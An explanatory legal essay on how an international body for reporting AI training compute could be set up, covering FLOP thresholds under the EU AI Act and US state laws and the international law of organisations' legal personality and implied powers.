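# Legal status and powers of an international body for AI compute reporting

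## What a compute reporting body would do, and which duties exist today

An international body for AI compute reporting ("the Agency" from here on) would be an organisation that states set up by treaty to collect and check reports on the computing power behind the largest AI systems. No such organisation exists. Proposals for one are usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Whether states could create the Agency is mostly a legal question, but the answer depends on exactly what firms would have to report and to whom.

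Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI system, together with the chips that supply it. In training, a developer adjusts a model's numerical parameters by running large amounts of data through it. Inference is the later use of the finished model. Training the most capable general-purpose models takes months and a large share of a company's chips, so only a few firms, known as frontier developers, do it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought that international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

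### Why regulators count compute

A regulator would rather know what a model can do than how much computation went into it. But developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen the model or done harm with it. Developers have to plan their compute in advance, so Belfield uses it as a stand-in for capability. Runs above a compute threshold get extra scrutiny early, while developers below it carry no extra burden. A compute threshold is the amount of computation, or the number of chips in one place, above which a legal duty applies.

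Compute is a better trigger for reporting duties than data or algorithms would be. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that outsiders can detect the power-hungry physical infrastructure that training runs need, that governments can withhold advanced chips through export controls and licences, and that computation can be counted. The supply chain is also narrow. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while the sensitive goods on the international nuclear export lists have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

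### One training run in three states

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. That total is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice (their utilisation), and the length of the run in seconds.

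Take a firm with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which trains a model for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 15 times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The run adds roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so it passes 10²⁵ FLOP on the third day and 10²⁶ on the 29th.

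Utilisation is the least certain number in this calculation. Someone who knew only the chips and the dates could conclude only that the run used at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is what the chips would do at full speed. A firm would have to claim a utilisation below 13% to report the same run as under 10²⁶ FLOP.

In this example, the firm has its legal seat in State A. It runs 70% of the work, about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in data centres in State B and the other 30%, about 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in State C. States A and B are members of the Agency, and State C is not. The Agency's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP.

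If the duty to report attaches to the run, all 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP count regardless of where the chips are, though the treaty must still specify who files the report. If it attaches to the firm, State A must make the firm report all its computing, including what it does in a country that hasn't joined the treaty. If it attaches to the site, the operator in State B reports 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the operator in State C reports nothing, both because State C never joined and because its share falls below the threshold. The report the Agency receives would then be accurate but would omit almost a third of the run's compute. If the firm had split the run evenly across four sites, each would have done 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no site would have had to report.

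### Reports, checks, licences and caps

A declaration is a report that a treaty or law requires. In the example, the firm declares that it plans or has finished a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The declaration does not stop the run or show that the figure is right.

Verification means checking whether declarations are correct (what they contain is true) and complete (nothing is missing). An inspector who confirms the 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in State B has shown that the declaration there is correct. The work in State C is a problem of completeness, which is probably harder to verify because inspectors have no declaration to lead them to it.

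Licensing goes further, because the firm may not start a run until a regulator agrees. A cap forbids any run above a given size, whatever precautions the developer offers. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would end the example run on day 29. Some engineers propose building caps into the hardware. Ansari describes a design in which chips halt once they reach a preset total, though no working prototype exists.

Belfield imagines governments introducing oversight in stages over the years. Firms would first notify the government of planned runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Meanwhile, auditors would receive usage reports from large data centres and later inspect the centres. A body that only collected declarations would be at the first stage and would have to trust every figure it received. The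 Agency, as defined here, receives and checks declarations but does not issue licences or set caps.

### The laws on the books

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest current threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The rule has applied since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*), and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the presumption (copied in Eduverse, *General-purpose AI models*). The Act counts the "cumulative" amount of computation (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter V*), so the firm in the example would add up its work in States B and C.

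A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The second trigger matters more in practice. Developers allocate compute up front, according to Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in its *Article 52*. The firm in the example would therefore know its rough total before training began, and the two weeks would run from when it knew.

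Three American states use a higher threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. California's SB 53 came first. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) counts compute from the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. Anyone who has started training and intends to use that much compute is also a frontier developer, so the company in the example is covered from the first day of its run, four weeks before it reaches the threshold.

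New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 copy the 10²⁶ figure and the rule on what to count. New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor each year begin in 2028. In all three states, the heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models that someone develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in New York, so it would cover a model trained entirely in States B and C as soon as New Yorkers could use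 it.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the states' threshold mirrors the federal reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order covered developers above 10²⁶ operations, as well as large computing clusters with fast internal networking and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. The 100,000 chips in the example reach exactly 10²⁰ FLOP per second at full speed. If they were split 70 to 30 between two countries, neither cluster would reach the cluster threshold, although the run would be at three times the threshold for models.

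President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no binding federal duty has replaced it. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes the current federal process, under Executive Order 14409, as voluntary. Ansari takes the revoked order as proof that compute reporting is administratively workable. An order that lasted fifteen months seems like weak evidence for that, and Ansari concedes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate when a developer had a reason to cheat.

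### Which of them require a compute figure

Surprisingly few do. The table sets out what a large developer has to file with an authority under each law.

| Law | Main filings | Recipient | Compute figure in the listed contents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold | European Commission | In effect, yes |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months; serious safety incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No |
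| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure statement every two years; risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No, but the office may ask for more |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statement every year; risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours; redacted audit report from 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; for incidents and the audit report also the attorney general | No, but the state agency may ask for more |
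| US federal law | None that binds | None | No |

A provider that notifies the Commission under the presumption thereby discloses that its model's training compute is or will be above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Article 52(1) requires it to include the information that demonstrates this. Annex XI of the AI Act also lists the computational resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations, among the technical documentation that a provider must keep and hand over on request. The Commission can therefore obtain a figure for a particular model, but it does not receive ongoing reports of who owns how many chips.

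The American statutes each use a FLOP threshold to determine which developers have duties, but those duties don't include reporting compute. AGORA's text of SB 53 requires the developer to publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things. The New York disclosure statement covers names, addresses, major owners and three contact persons. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a similar statement, and the bill's engrossed version, an earlier stage of the text, lists the same four items. An official who reads such a filing can infer that the developer has passed 10²⁶ FLOP, or means to, but can't distinguish the run in the example from one ten times its size, because both would produce the same form.

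This could change in New York and Illinois without new legislation. Under both statutes, the disclosure statement must contain all the information the responsible office requires, and New York's expressly lets the office consider further reporting duties. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file. Neither statute sets a safety test that the developer must pass before filing, so the two systems are closer to registers than to licensing schemes.

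The revoked federal order was the only American instrument that directly required compute figures. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

These laws also provide no technical means of checking a reported figure. Ansari found that the EU, the former US federal regime and the United Kingdom's voluntary scheme all relied on developers' self-reported numbers. The Illinois auditors will examine whether a firm has met its safety and transparency duties, which is different from counting its FLOP. California's legislature seems to have recognised this problem. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on updating the law's definitions and consider whether someone other than the developer could verify who falls within them.

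### Is compute the right thing to count?

The main objection to compute thresholds is that the relationship between a model's training compute, measured in FLOP, and its capabilities keeps changing.

Algorithmic progress is the clearest example, because better methods achieve the same capability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the compute a given model needs every year. A developer could then reproduce the model in the example with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP after one year and 7.8 × 10²⁵ after two, under the threshold and with no duty to report it. The largest training runs also keep growing, and Ansari cites an estimate that training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore continues to cover models that have become ordinary and misses capable models trained with less compute. GPT-4, for example, would still count as a systemic-risk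 model under the European threshold.

Work done after the main training run makes compute even harder to count. The three states include a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which covers some of this work. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is harder to account for because the small model's total may include none of the compute behind the ability it gains from the large one. The thresholds also exclude inference, so a developer can get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, without adding to the training total.

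Defenders of thresholds mostly accept all this, but reply that compute only has to decide who gets a closer look. The AI Act follows that design. Its threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), and it creates only a presumption. A provider may contest the classification by showing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission may also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and under Article 51(3) it must amend the threshold when algorithms or hardware improve enough to require it. No formula updates the threshold automatically, as Ansari notes, so it changes only when the Commission acts.

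This is a fairly convincing defence of domestic thresholds, because a filter that catches too many models does little damage if a second stage can release the harmless ones. It is less convincing for models below the threshold, which never reach the second stage unless the regulator learns of them some other way. It also fits the Agency less well than the Commission, because an organisation that receives only compute figures has no second stage of its own. Its reports would still be useful, since governments might want to know about a very large undeclared training run, but someone else would have to examine the models. The treaty that creates the organisation would also need a way to change the threshold faster than states usually amend treaties.

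### No international recipient

The Commission comes closest to being an international recipient of compute information, because states created the EU by treaty. But it administers the law of one market and receives information only about models that reach that market. No global body can legally require anyone to report compute figures. Existing international AI bodies give advice, hold meetings or write standards. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders called on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to Biometric Update. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign.

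The Agency would need four things to obtain a figure for the example run that other states could rely on. It would need legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name, so that it could conclude an agreement to let its inspectors into State B. Its founding treaty would have to give it the power to demand the declaration and to check it. Its rules would have to reach a private firm that never signed the treaty, through State A's domestic law, and if possible a data centre in a country that stayed out. There would also have to be enforcement, some consequence for the firm or for State A if the declaration gave 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the run had used 3.1 × 10²⁶.

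## What makes an organisation a legal person in international law

States have international legal personality, meaning rights and duties of their own under international law, simply because they are states. An organisation needs it so that states can owe obligations to it directly. If State B promises to admit the Agency's inspectors and the Agency is not a legal person, State B owes that promise only to the other member states. If State B then kept the inspectors out of a data centre, another member state could complain, but the Agency could not, because it would have no rights of its own under international law.

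International legal personality is different from domestic legal capacity, which is the ability to make contracts, own property and sue in a particular country's courts, and which comes from that country's own law. An organisation with international personality has only the rights that fit its purposes, while a state has the full set. Personality also gives an organisation no authority over anyone else, just as being a legal person in its home country doesn't entitle a company to see a competitor's accounts.

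In *Recognition and International Legal Personality of Non-State Actors*, Czapliński writes that states and international organisations are undoubtedly subjects of international law, but that the position of other bodies is unclear. It therefore matters whether the Agency would count as an international organisation, and whether a country that never joined would have to treat it as one.

### Reparation for Injuries

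Most of the law on this goes back to *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, meaning a legal answer to a UN body rather than a judgment between two states. In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could bring an international claim against a state responsible for such an injury, for the harm to both the UN and the victim. Israel, from which the UN later claimed compensation, joined the UN only in May 1949, a month after the Court answered, so the judges had to consider claims against non-members as well.

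The UN Charter has no clause that gives the UN international personality, so the judges looked at what the founders had set the organisation up to do. Their full opinion (United Nations, 1949) lists the evidence. The Charter created organs with special tasks and required members to assist the UN and carry out the Security Council's decisions. It gave the UN legal capacity, privileges and immunities in every member's territory, and provided for agreements between the UN and its members. The UN had also begun to conclude treaties. The judges singled out the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which in their view created rights and duties between the UN and each signatory.

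The judges inferred from this that the UN was exercising functions and rights which "can only be explained" if it had a large measure of international personality. Without that personality, the UN could not do what its founders intended. By giving the UN those functions, the members had also given it the legal competence to carry them out. The judges added that this did not make the UN a state, let alone a "super-State", but meant that it could hold international rights and duties and defend its rights by bringing claims.

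The judges still had to show that the UN's rights included this kind of claim. Their argument was more or less one of convenience. The UN could not work effectively if every claim needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries, so its members must have given it the capacity to claim for itself. By eleven votes to four, the judges extended this capacity to claims for compensation for the victim. The Charter does not mention this power, which is an early example of the implied powers discussed in the next section.

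Klabbers (2025), in *The Vacuum Assumption in International Organizations Law*, points out that nobody had asked the Court about personality, and that its example was wrong because the UN has never been a party to the 1946 convention. The mistake probably matters little, because the UN had signed a headquarters agreement with the United States in 1947, which it could hardly have done without being a legal person. A more serious weakness is the inference that an organisation has personality because it needs it. This inference holds only if the founders wanted the organisation to succeed and had not deliberately withheld the means.

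The argument would fit the Agency quite well, but only because the Agency would check declarations. An inspectorate would barely function if every inspection agreement had to go through all its members' foreign ministries. A body that only collected and published figures could operate as an office inside one member's government, so a court would have much less reason to infer that it was a separate legal person.

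The International Court of Justice explained in a single sentence why the UN's legal personality holds even against states that never joined. It said that fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", had the power to create an entity with this "objective international personality". The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim from a non-member for damage to the UN itself. They did not explain whether the number of founders was essential to this or just a description of the UN.

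### The founders' will or the facts

Two theories fill that gap, and they give different answers for a small organisation.

The will theory assumes that states make international law by agreeing to it. An organisation is created by such an agreement, so it has whatever legal personality its founders intended, whether stated or implied. But an agreement generally creates duties only for its parties. State C therefore need not treat the Agency as a legal person until State C recognises it as one, which it could do in a formal statement or by signing an agreement with the Agency.

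Klabbers describes the will theory as overwhelmingly popular, and finds it striking that so few founding treaties expressly grant the personality that supposedly depends on them. Nineteenth-century unions, such as the telegraph and postal unions, had no such clause, and express grants were still comparatively rare about two decades ago. His explanation is that it never occurred to founders that an organisation would need to deal with anyone but its own members. A defender of the will theory can reply that founders may confer personality by implication, as in the 1949 opinion. That is true, but when judges infer the founders' will from the organisation's functions, their finding rests mostly on facts about the organisation.

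The rival theory, which the Norwegian lawyer Finn Seyersted developed in the 1960s, makes the facts decisive from the outset. It holds that international law itself makes certain bodies legal persons, much as it does a territory with a population and an effective government. Under the theory, an organisation qualifies if it has at least one organ that no single state controls and that can form a will of its own. If the Agency's governing board could order an inspection by majority vote over State B's objection, the board would have such a will. The Agency would then be a legal person whether or not its treaty mentioned the subject, and State C could not deny its personality because it came from general international law.

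In 1931, the Italian Court of Cassation ruled on a compensation claim by Mr Profili, an employee dismissed by the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome. It held that Italian courts had no jurisdiction because the Institute was autonomous and free from interference by any one member. Klabbers cautions that the Italian judges used "international legal personality" to mean that the Institute ran its own internal affairs, whereas in 1949 the term meant the ability to act internationally. *Profili* therefore shows a court giving weight to autonomy, but it does not establish that outsiders must accept an autonomous organisation's legal personality.

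Fry (2018) puts an organisation's rights ahead of its functions in deciding whether it is a legal person. For the Agency, that would shift attention from its purpose to the rights its members had given it.

Suppose that twelve states establish the Agency, and officials of State C, a non-member, break into its database and copy the declarations. Under the will theory, State C can refuse to recognise the Agency as a claimant, and each of the twelve members would have to claim for its own losses. Under the autonomy theory, the Agency can claim in its own name. The 1949 opinion doesn't decide between these outcomes, because it concerned an organisation created by the vast majority of states, and twelve states are only about 6% of the UN's 193 members.

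The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) gives the Agency its best support. The Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, read the Court as leaning towards the view that personality, where it exists, is objective, and it set no minimum number of members. Its commentary, however, is about states that want to hold an organisation responsible for a wrong. Such states have little reason to deny that the organisation exists, but State C would have a strong reason to do so when defending itself against a claim. A small Agency would therefore be unwise to rely on the commentary, and would do better to get State C to sign an agreement, even a modest one about exchanging information.

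Even if the Agency won the argument, it would still have to show that State C had broken an obligation owed to it. No international tribunal could hear the claim without State C's consent, and the International Court of Justice decides contentious cases only between states. In practice, the Agency would have to protest and negotiate. Under either theory, State C would not have to report the 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the firm ran there.

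### The wording of four treaties

Founders can reduce the uncertainty, at least among themselves, by stating in the treaty that the organisation has legal personality. The table compares these clauses for the International Criminal Court, the International Seabed Authority (which administers deep-seabed mining), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

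| Clause | International personality | Extent of legal capacity | Where the capacity applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, article 4(1) | "shall have international legal personality" | What is "necessary for the exercise of its functions and the fulfilment of its purposes" | Not specified |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, article 176 | "shall have international legal personality" | The same words | Not specified |
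| Chemical Weapons Convention, article VIII(48) | Not mentioned | What is "necessary for the exercise of its functions" | A member's territory and "any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that member |
| IAEA Statute, article XV(A) | Not mentioned | What is "necessary for the exercise of its functions" | "in the territory of each member" |

The Rome Statute grants the International Criminal Court international legal personality in one sentence and then provides that it shall "also" have legal capacity, so the drafters evidently saw the two as separate. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea grants both in a single sentence. The founding treaties of the two organisations with the most inspection experience grant only legal capacity in domestic law.

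An organisation can be a legal person in international law even if its founding treaty does not say so. The IAEA, for example, has concluded safeguards agreements, the legal basis for its inspections, with more than 180 states, and it must be a party to each one. According to the International Law Commission, acquiring international personality does not depend on a clause about legal capacity in members' territory, because the purpose of such a clause is to make members recognise the organisation in their own law. The Commission cites a 1999 judgment in which the Italian Court of Cassation held that a treaty duty to recognise an organisation's personality, once legislation had put it into effect, gave the organisation personality only in the domestic law of the states that made the treaty.

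The best clause for the Agency would probably combine the two models. An express grant, as in the Rome Statute, has no downside and would stop a member from arguing later that the Agency was only a forum for meetings. The wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention would then settle where the Agency has capacity. Its phrase "jurisdiction or control" reaches beyond a member's land territory, so it could cover a data centre on an overseas military base or aboard a ship that flies the member's flag. The IAEA's wording might not cover these. Neither part of the clause would add to the Agency's standing in State C.

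### The 2011 definition and some hard cases

The International Law Commission's definition of an international organisation has two parts. The founding document must be a treaty or some other instrument that international law governs, and the organisation must be a legal person in its own right, separate from its members. It may have other entities as members, but only in addition to states.

The definition assumes legal personality without explaining how an organisation acquires it. The Commission reports that some lawyers think a single obligation under international law is enough, while others require more. It observes that the International Court of Justice has not set a very high threshold. The Commission adopted the definition only for the purposes of its articles on responsibility.

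The Commission has since returned to the subject in its work on how organisations settle disputes. In 2023 it provisionally adopted a new definition (International Law Commission, 2024), which keeps the elements of the 2011 definition and also requires the organisation to have at least one organ capable of expressing a will distinct from that of its members. This requirement brings the central idea of the autonomy theory into the text. The definition is not final. In a statement to the International Law Commission (2026), the chair of its drafting committee described work to finish a first reading of the guidelines that contain it.

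Neither definition depends on the number of founders. The Commission's 2011 examples include the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which one state and the UN created together. The form of the founding instrument matters much more. More than 70 states belong to the World Conservation Union, and twenty states founded the Institut du Monde Arabe in Paris, but the Commission excludes both because domestic law governs their founding instruments. If the twelve founders registered the Agency as a foundation under the host country's law, it would also fall outside the definition, however many governments sat on its board.

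The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) shows what happens when states create an organisation without a founding treaty. It has 57 participating states, a secretary general, a budget and field missions. Its founding document, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, is a political commitment that the signatories did not intend to be legally binding. Negotiators drafted a convention on the OSCE's legal personality in 2007, but the states never adopted it. Under the will theory, this looks like a deliberate refusal to make the OSCE a legal person. The autonomy theory supports personality, but only weakly, because the OSCE decides by consensus and any participating state can block a decision. Some host countries have given it legal capacity or made agreements with it, and it is probably a legal person at least in its relations with them. An Agency founded by a summit declaration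 would be in the same position. It could hire staff and open an office, but every inspection agreement would raise the question of who was legally a party to it.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is an easier case because it is not a legal person and does not claim to be one. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, the Bank for International Settlements provides its secretariat, and under its charter its decisions have no legal force. Governments around the world nevertheless write its capital standards for banks into their own law. NYU Law (2009), a course outline on international organisations, lists the committee under "decreasing need for legal personhood", together with the meetings of parties that many treaties set up. A compute committee on the Basel model could agree on how to count FLOP and what a declaration should contain, but it could not become a party to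 an inspection agreement with State B. Each member would have to conclude its own.

Meetings of parties are harder to classify. The climate convention of 1992, for example, has a conference of the parties that takes decisions every year and a permanent secretariat in Bonn. A treaty set them up, so they meet the first part of the definition, but it is unclear whether they form a separate legal person or are only a group of states that meets regularly and employs staff. In 1996 the secretariat signed a headquarters agreement with Germany and the UN, which is hard to explain unless the secretariat, or the convention body behind it, can hold international rights. But a right to run an office doesn't imply a right to carry out inspections, so states that chose this lighter form for compute reporting would need to spell out who may conclude inspection agreements.

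Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of national AI institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has no founding instrument under international law, so it is not an international organisation. Having government agencies as members would not disqualify it, because the International Law Commission accepts that states can take part through their agencies. The Commission gives the example of the Arab States Broadcasting Union, whose full members are broadcasting organisations. The network's governments could adopt a founding instrument later, as the Nordic countries did for the Nordic Council, which began without a treaty. Until then, any access to a data centre or a firm's records depends on what each institute can arrange in its own country.

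### What the Agency could do as a legal person

Personality would let the Agency conclude the inspection agreement with State B itself, and the agreement would stay in force if the membership changed.

As a legal person, the Agency could own the declarations it received and take on a duty to keep them secret. If the members owned the data jointly, each might claim a copy, and a firm would have good reason to withhold information. The Agency also needs legal capacity under local law to rent offices or buy servers.

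The Agency could employ inspectors who answered only to it. In *Reparation for Injuries*, the judges reasoned that the UN had to be able to protect its agents itself, because an agent who had to rely on his own state for protection might lose his independence. The same would apply to an inspector from State A sent to check a rival country's data centre. The Agency would also need its own system for staff disputes. Klabbers notes that *Profili* left the Institute's employees able to complain only to the management they were in dispute with, and that the case is often credited with spurring the creation of international staff tribunals.

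Finally, the Agency could bring claims. If State B's police detained an inspector and seized her equipment in breach of the agreement, the Agency could protest, request an enquiry, negotiate and, if State B had consented, go to arbitration. It could seek compensation for its own losses and, on the reasoning of the International Court of Justice's 1949 Reparation for Injuries opinion, for the inspector's.

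All these rights are rights against states. Suppose that State B has signed the agreement but passed no law to carry it out, and that the manager of the firm's data centre turns the inspectors away. State B owes the Agency a duty to let the inspectors in, but the firm promised nothing and has broken no duty to the Agency. The Agency can demand that State B get the inspectors in and can bring a claim against State B if it doesn't. Whether the manager must admit them depends on State B's law. Even the 1949 opinion, which gave the UN about as much personality as any organisation has, defined personality as the ability to rely on obligations that bind the organisation's members.

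An organisation has only the powers that fit the purposes for which states created it, so legal personality does not determine how much the Agency may ask of State B. An organisation that may only send out questionnaires can be as much a legal person as one that may inspect every data centre in a country.

### Domestic capacity: the Tin Council and the Arab Monetary Fund

An organisation can be a legal person internationally and still have no standing before a national judge. Two English cases show how this works.

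The International Tin Council, which 23 states and the European Economic Community ran from London, bought and sold tin to keep the price stable. In October 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and metal brokers several hundred million pounds. The creditors sued the member states, arguing among other things that the Council was only a name for its members trading together, or that it had acted as their agent.

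The House of Lords, then the highest British court, rejected these arguments in 1989. British courts do not enforce a treaty until legislation has brought it into domestic law, and no legislation had done so for the tin agreement. But a government order of 1972 had given the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate", which made it a separate person in English law, much like a company. The creditors had made their contracts with that person, so they could not recover the debts from its members. In the Law Lords' view, the Council existed in English law because of the order, and the treaty alone would not have been enough. (The later section on liability covers who pays when an organisation causes loss.)

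That reasoning created a problem for organisations that Britain had never joined. The Arab Monetary Fund, an organisation of Arab states with its seat in Abu Dhabi, sued its former director-general, Jawad Hashim, in London for allegedly taking about $50 million. Britain was not a member of the Fund and had made no order about it. Hashim argued that the Fund therefore did not exist in English law, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

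The House of Lords reversed that decision in 1991, with one judge dissenting. The United Arab Emirates had given the Fund legal personality in its own law by decree, and English courts recognise bodies created by a foreign country's law, so the Fund could sue on the same footing as a foreign company. The result is slightly odd, because some twenty governments had founded the Fund by treaty, but the court recognised it as a body created by Emirati law. This allowed the claim to go ahead without changing the rule that a treaty has no effect in English courts unless it has been incorporated into domestic law.

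Other countries' courts may take a different approach, but the two cases suggest that the founding treaty should oblige every member to give the Agency legal capacity, and that the host country should pass its law before the Agency signs a lease or hires anyone. The host's law would matter most in State C. If a contractor there leaked the declarations, and State C's courts followed the English approach, the Agency could sue as a body created by the host country's law, even while State C's government denied that it was a legal person in international law.

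## Which powers the founding treaty must grant

As a legal person, the Agency could ask State A how much compute the firm's training run used, and State A could decline to answer. Legal personality makes the Agency capable of holding a right to that figure, but the right itself must come from a rule that binds State A. For an international organisation, that rule is nearly always in the founding treaty.

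Attributed powers are those the founding treaty expressly gives an organisation. Implied powers are those the organisation needs to carry out the functions the treaty assigns, even though the text does not state them. Under the principle of speciality, an organisation may use its powers only for the purposes for which states created it.

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, set out the basic position in 1927 in a case about the European Commission of the Danube, which managed shipping on the river. It held that the Commission was not a state and had only the functions its statute gave it, but could exercise them "to their full extent" unless the statute restricted it. *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice's leading opinion on speciality, quoted this passage with approval.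 The Agency would therefore start with only the powers in its treaty, but the treaty would not have to be read narrowly.

### Implied powers: staff awards and peacekeeping bills

The usual test for an implied power comes from *Reparation for Injuries*, where the judges held that the UN had powers given to it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". Two later opinions, both about money, show which powers judges have been willing to imply.

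In *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice concluded that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay compensation awarded by the UN's staff tribunal. The vote was nine to three, according to the United Nations. The Assembly had asked for the Court's opinion after the Secretary-General requested $179,420 to pay awards to employees he had dismissed during the American anti-communist investigations.

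The UN Charter does not mention a staff tribunal. But the UN is immune from suit in national courts, so without a tribunal its employees would have had no remedy, which the judges thought hard to reconcile with the Charter's aim of promoting justice. They also thought the Secretariat would work less efficiently without one. They concluded that the power to create a tribunal was essential, and that the General Assembly had used it to set up a real court whose awards bound the Assembly itself.

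*Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* argues that there was no need to imply a power, because Article 22 of the Charter already let the Assembly create subsidiary organs. It adds that an implied power cannot be used to get around the limits of an express one. If the Agency's treaty let inspectors visit declared data centres and did not mention any others, a judge who agreed with Hackworth would conclude that inspectors had no power to visit the others.

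The International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) concerned the cost of UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo. Several members, including the Soviet Union and France, had refused to pay for one or both. Opponents argued that only the Security Council could act on peace and security, so the General Assembly could not make members pay for such operations. The court held by nine to five that the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which the Charter lets the Assembly divide among the members.

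The International Court of Justice (1962) compared the UN's spending with the UN's stated purposes. The court presumes that an action was within the UN's powers if the UN can fairly claim that the action was "appropriate for the fulfilment" of one of those purposes. "Appropriate" is looser than "essential", and keeping the peace is a very broad purpose.

The judges were more careful about territory. The Assembly could set up bodies to investigate, observe and supervise, but what those bodies could do depended on the consent of the states concerned. The force in the Middle East had entered Egypt with the Egyptian government's agreement, and only the Security Council could order coercive action. The implied powers in these opinions let the UN claim compensation, run a tribunal and pay its bills, but none of the opinions required an unwilling state to admit anyone.

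### Speciality: the World Health Organization's question

In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, in which all members of the World Health Organization (WHO) sit, voted to ask the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution, given the health and environmental effects. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (Weeramantry, 1996) gives the result of the secret ballot as 73 to 40. Just before the vote, the WHO's legal counsel had told the delegates that the lawfulness of nuclear weapons was outside the organisation's normal mandate.

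The judges agreed with the counsel and declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. Under the UN Charter, a specialised agency such as the WHO may ask for an opinion if the General Assembly has authorised it to, the question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO had authorisation under a 1948 agreement with the UN, and the judges accepted that a question with obvious political aspects could still be legal, but they found that this question fell outside the scope of the WHO's activities.

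To determine the scope of the WHO's powers, the judges read its constitution as they would any treaty, considering its ordinary words, context and purpose, and how members had applied it. None of the 22 functions listed in the constitution mentions or depends on the legality of anything hazardous to health. The WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare to treat victims, but the injuries would be the same whether or not the attack was lawful. The last function, taking "all necessary action" to attain the WHO's objective, did not extend its powers to questions of legality.

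The judges then considered implied powers and found that a power to address the legality of weapons was not a necessary implication of the WHO's purposes. They also looked at the UN system as a whole, in which states had given questions of force and disarmament to the UN itself. The idea of a specialised agency would lose its meaning if any agency could take up whatever affected its objectives. The WHO's past practice did not support a power to address legality, because its earlier reports had dealt with the health effects of nuclear war and not its legality. The 1993 vote did not support one either, because a majority that follows the correct procedure can still adopt a resolution outside the organisation's powers.

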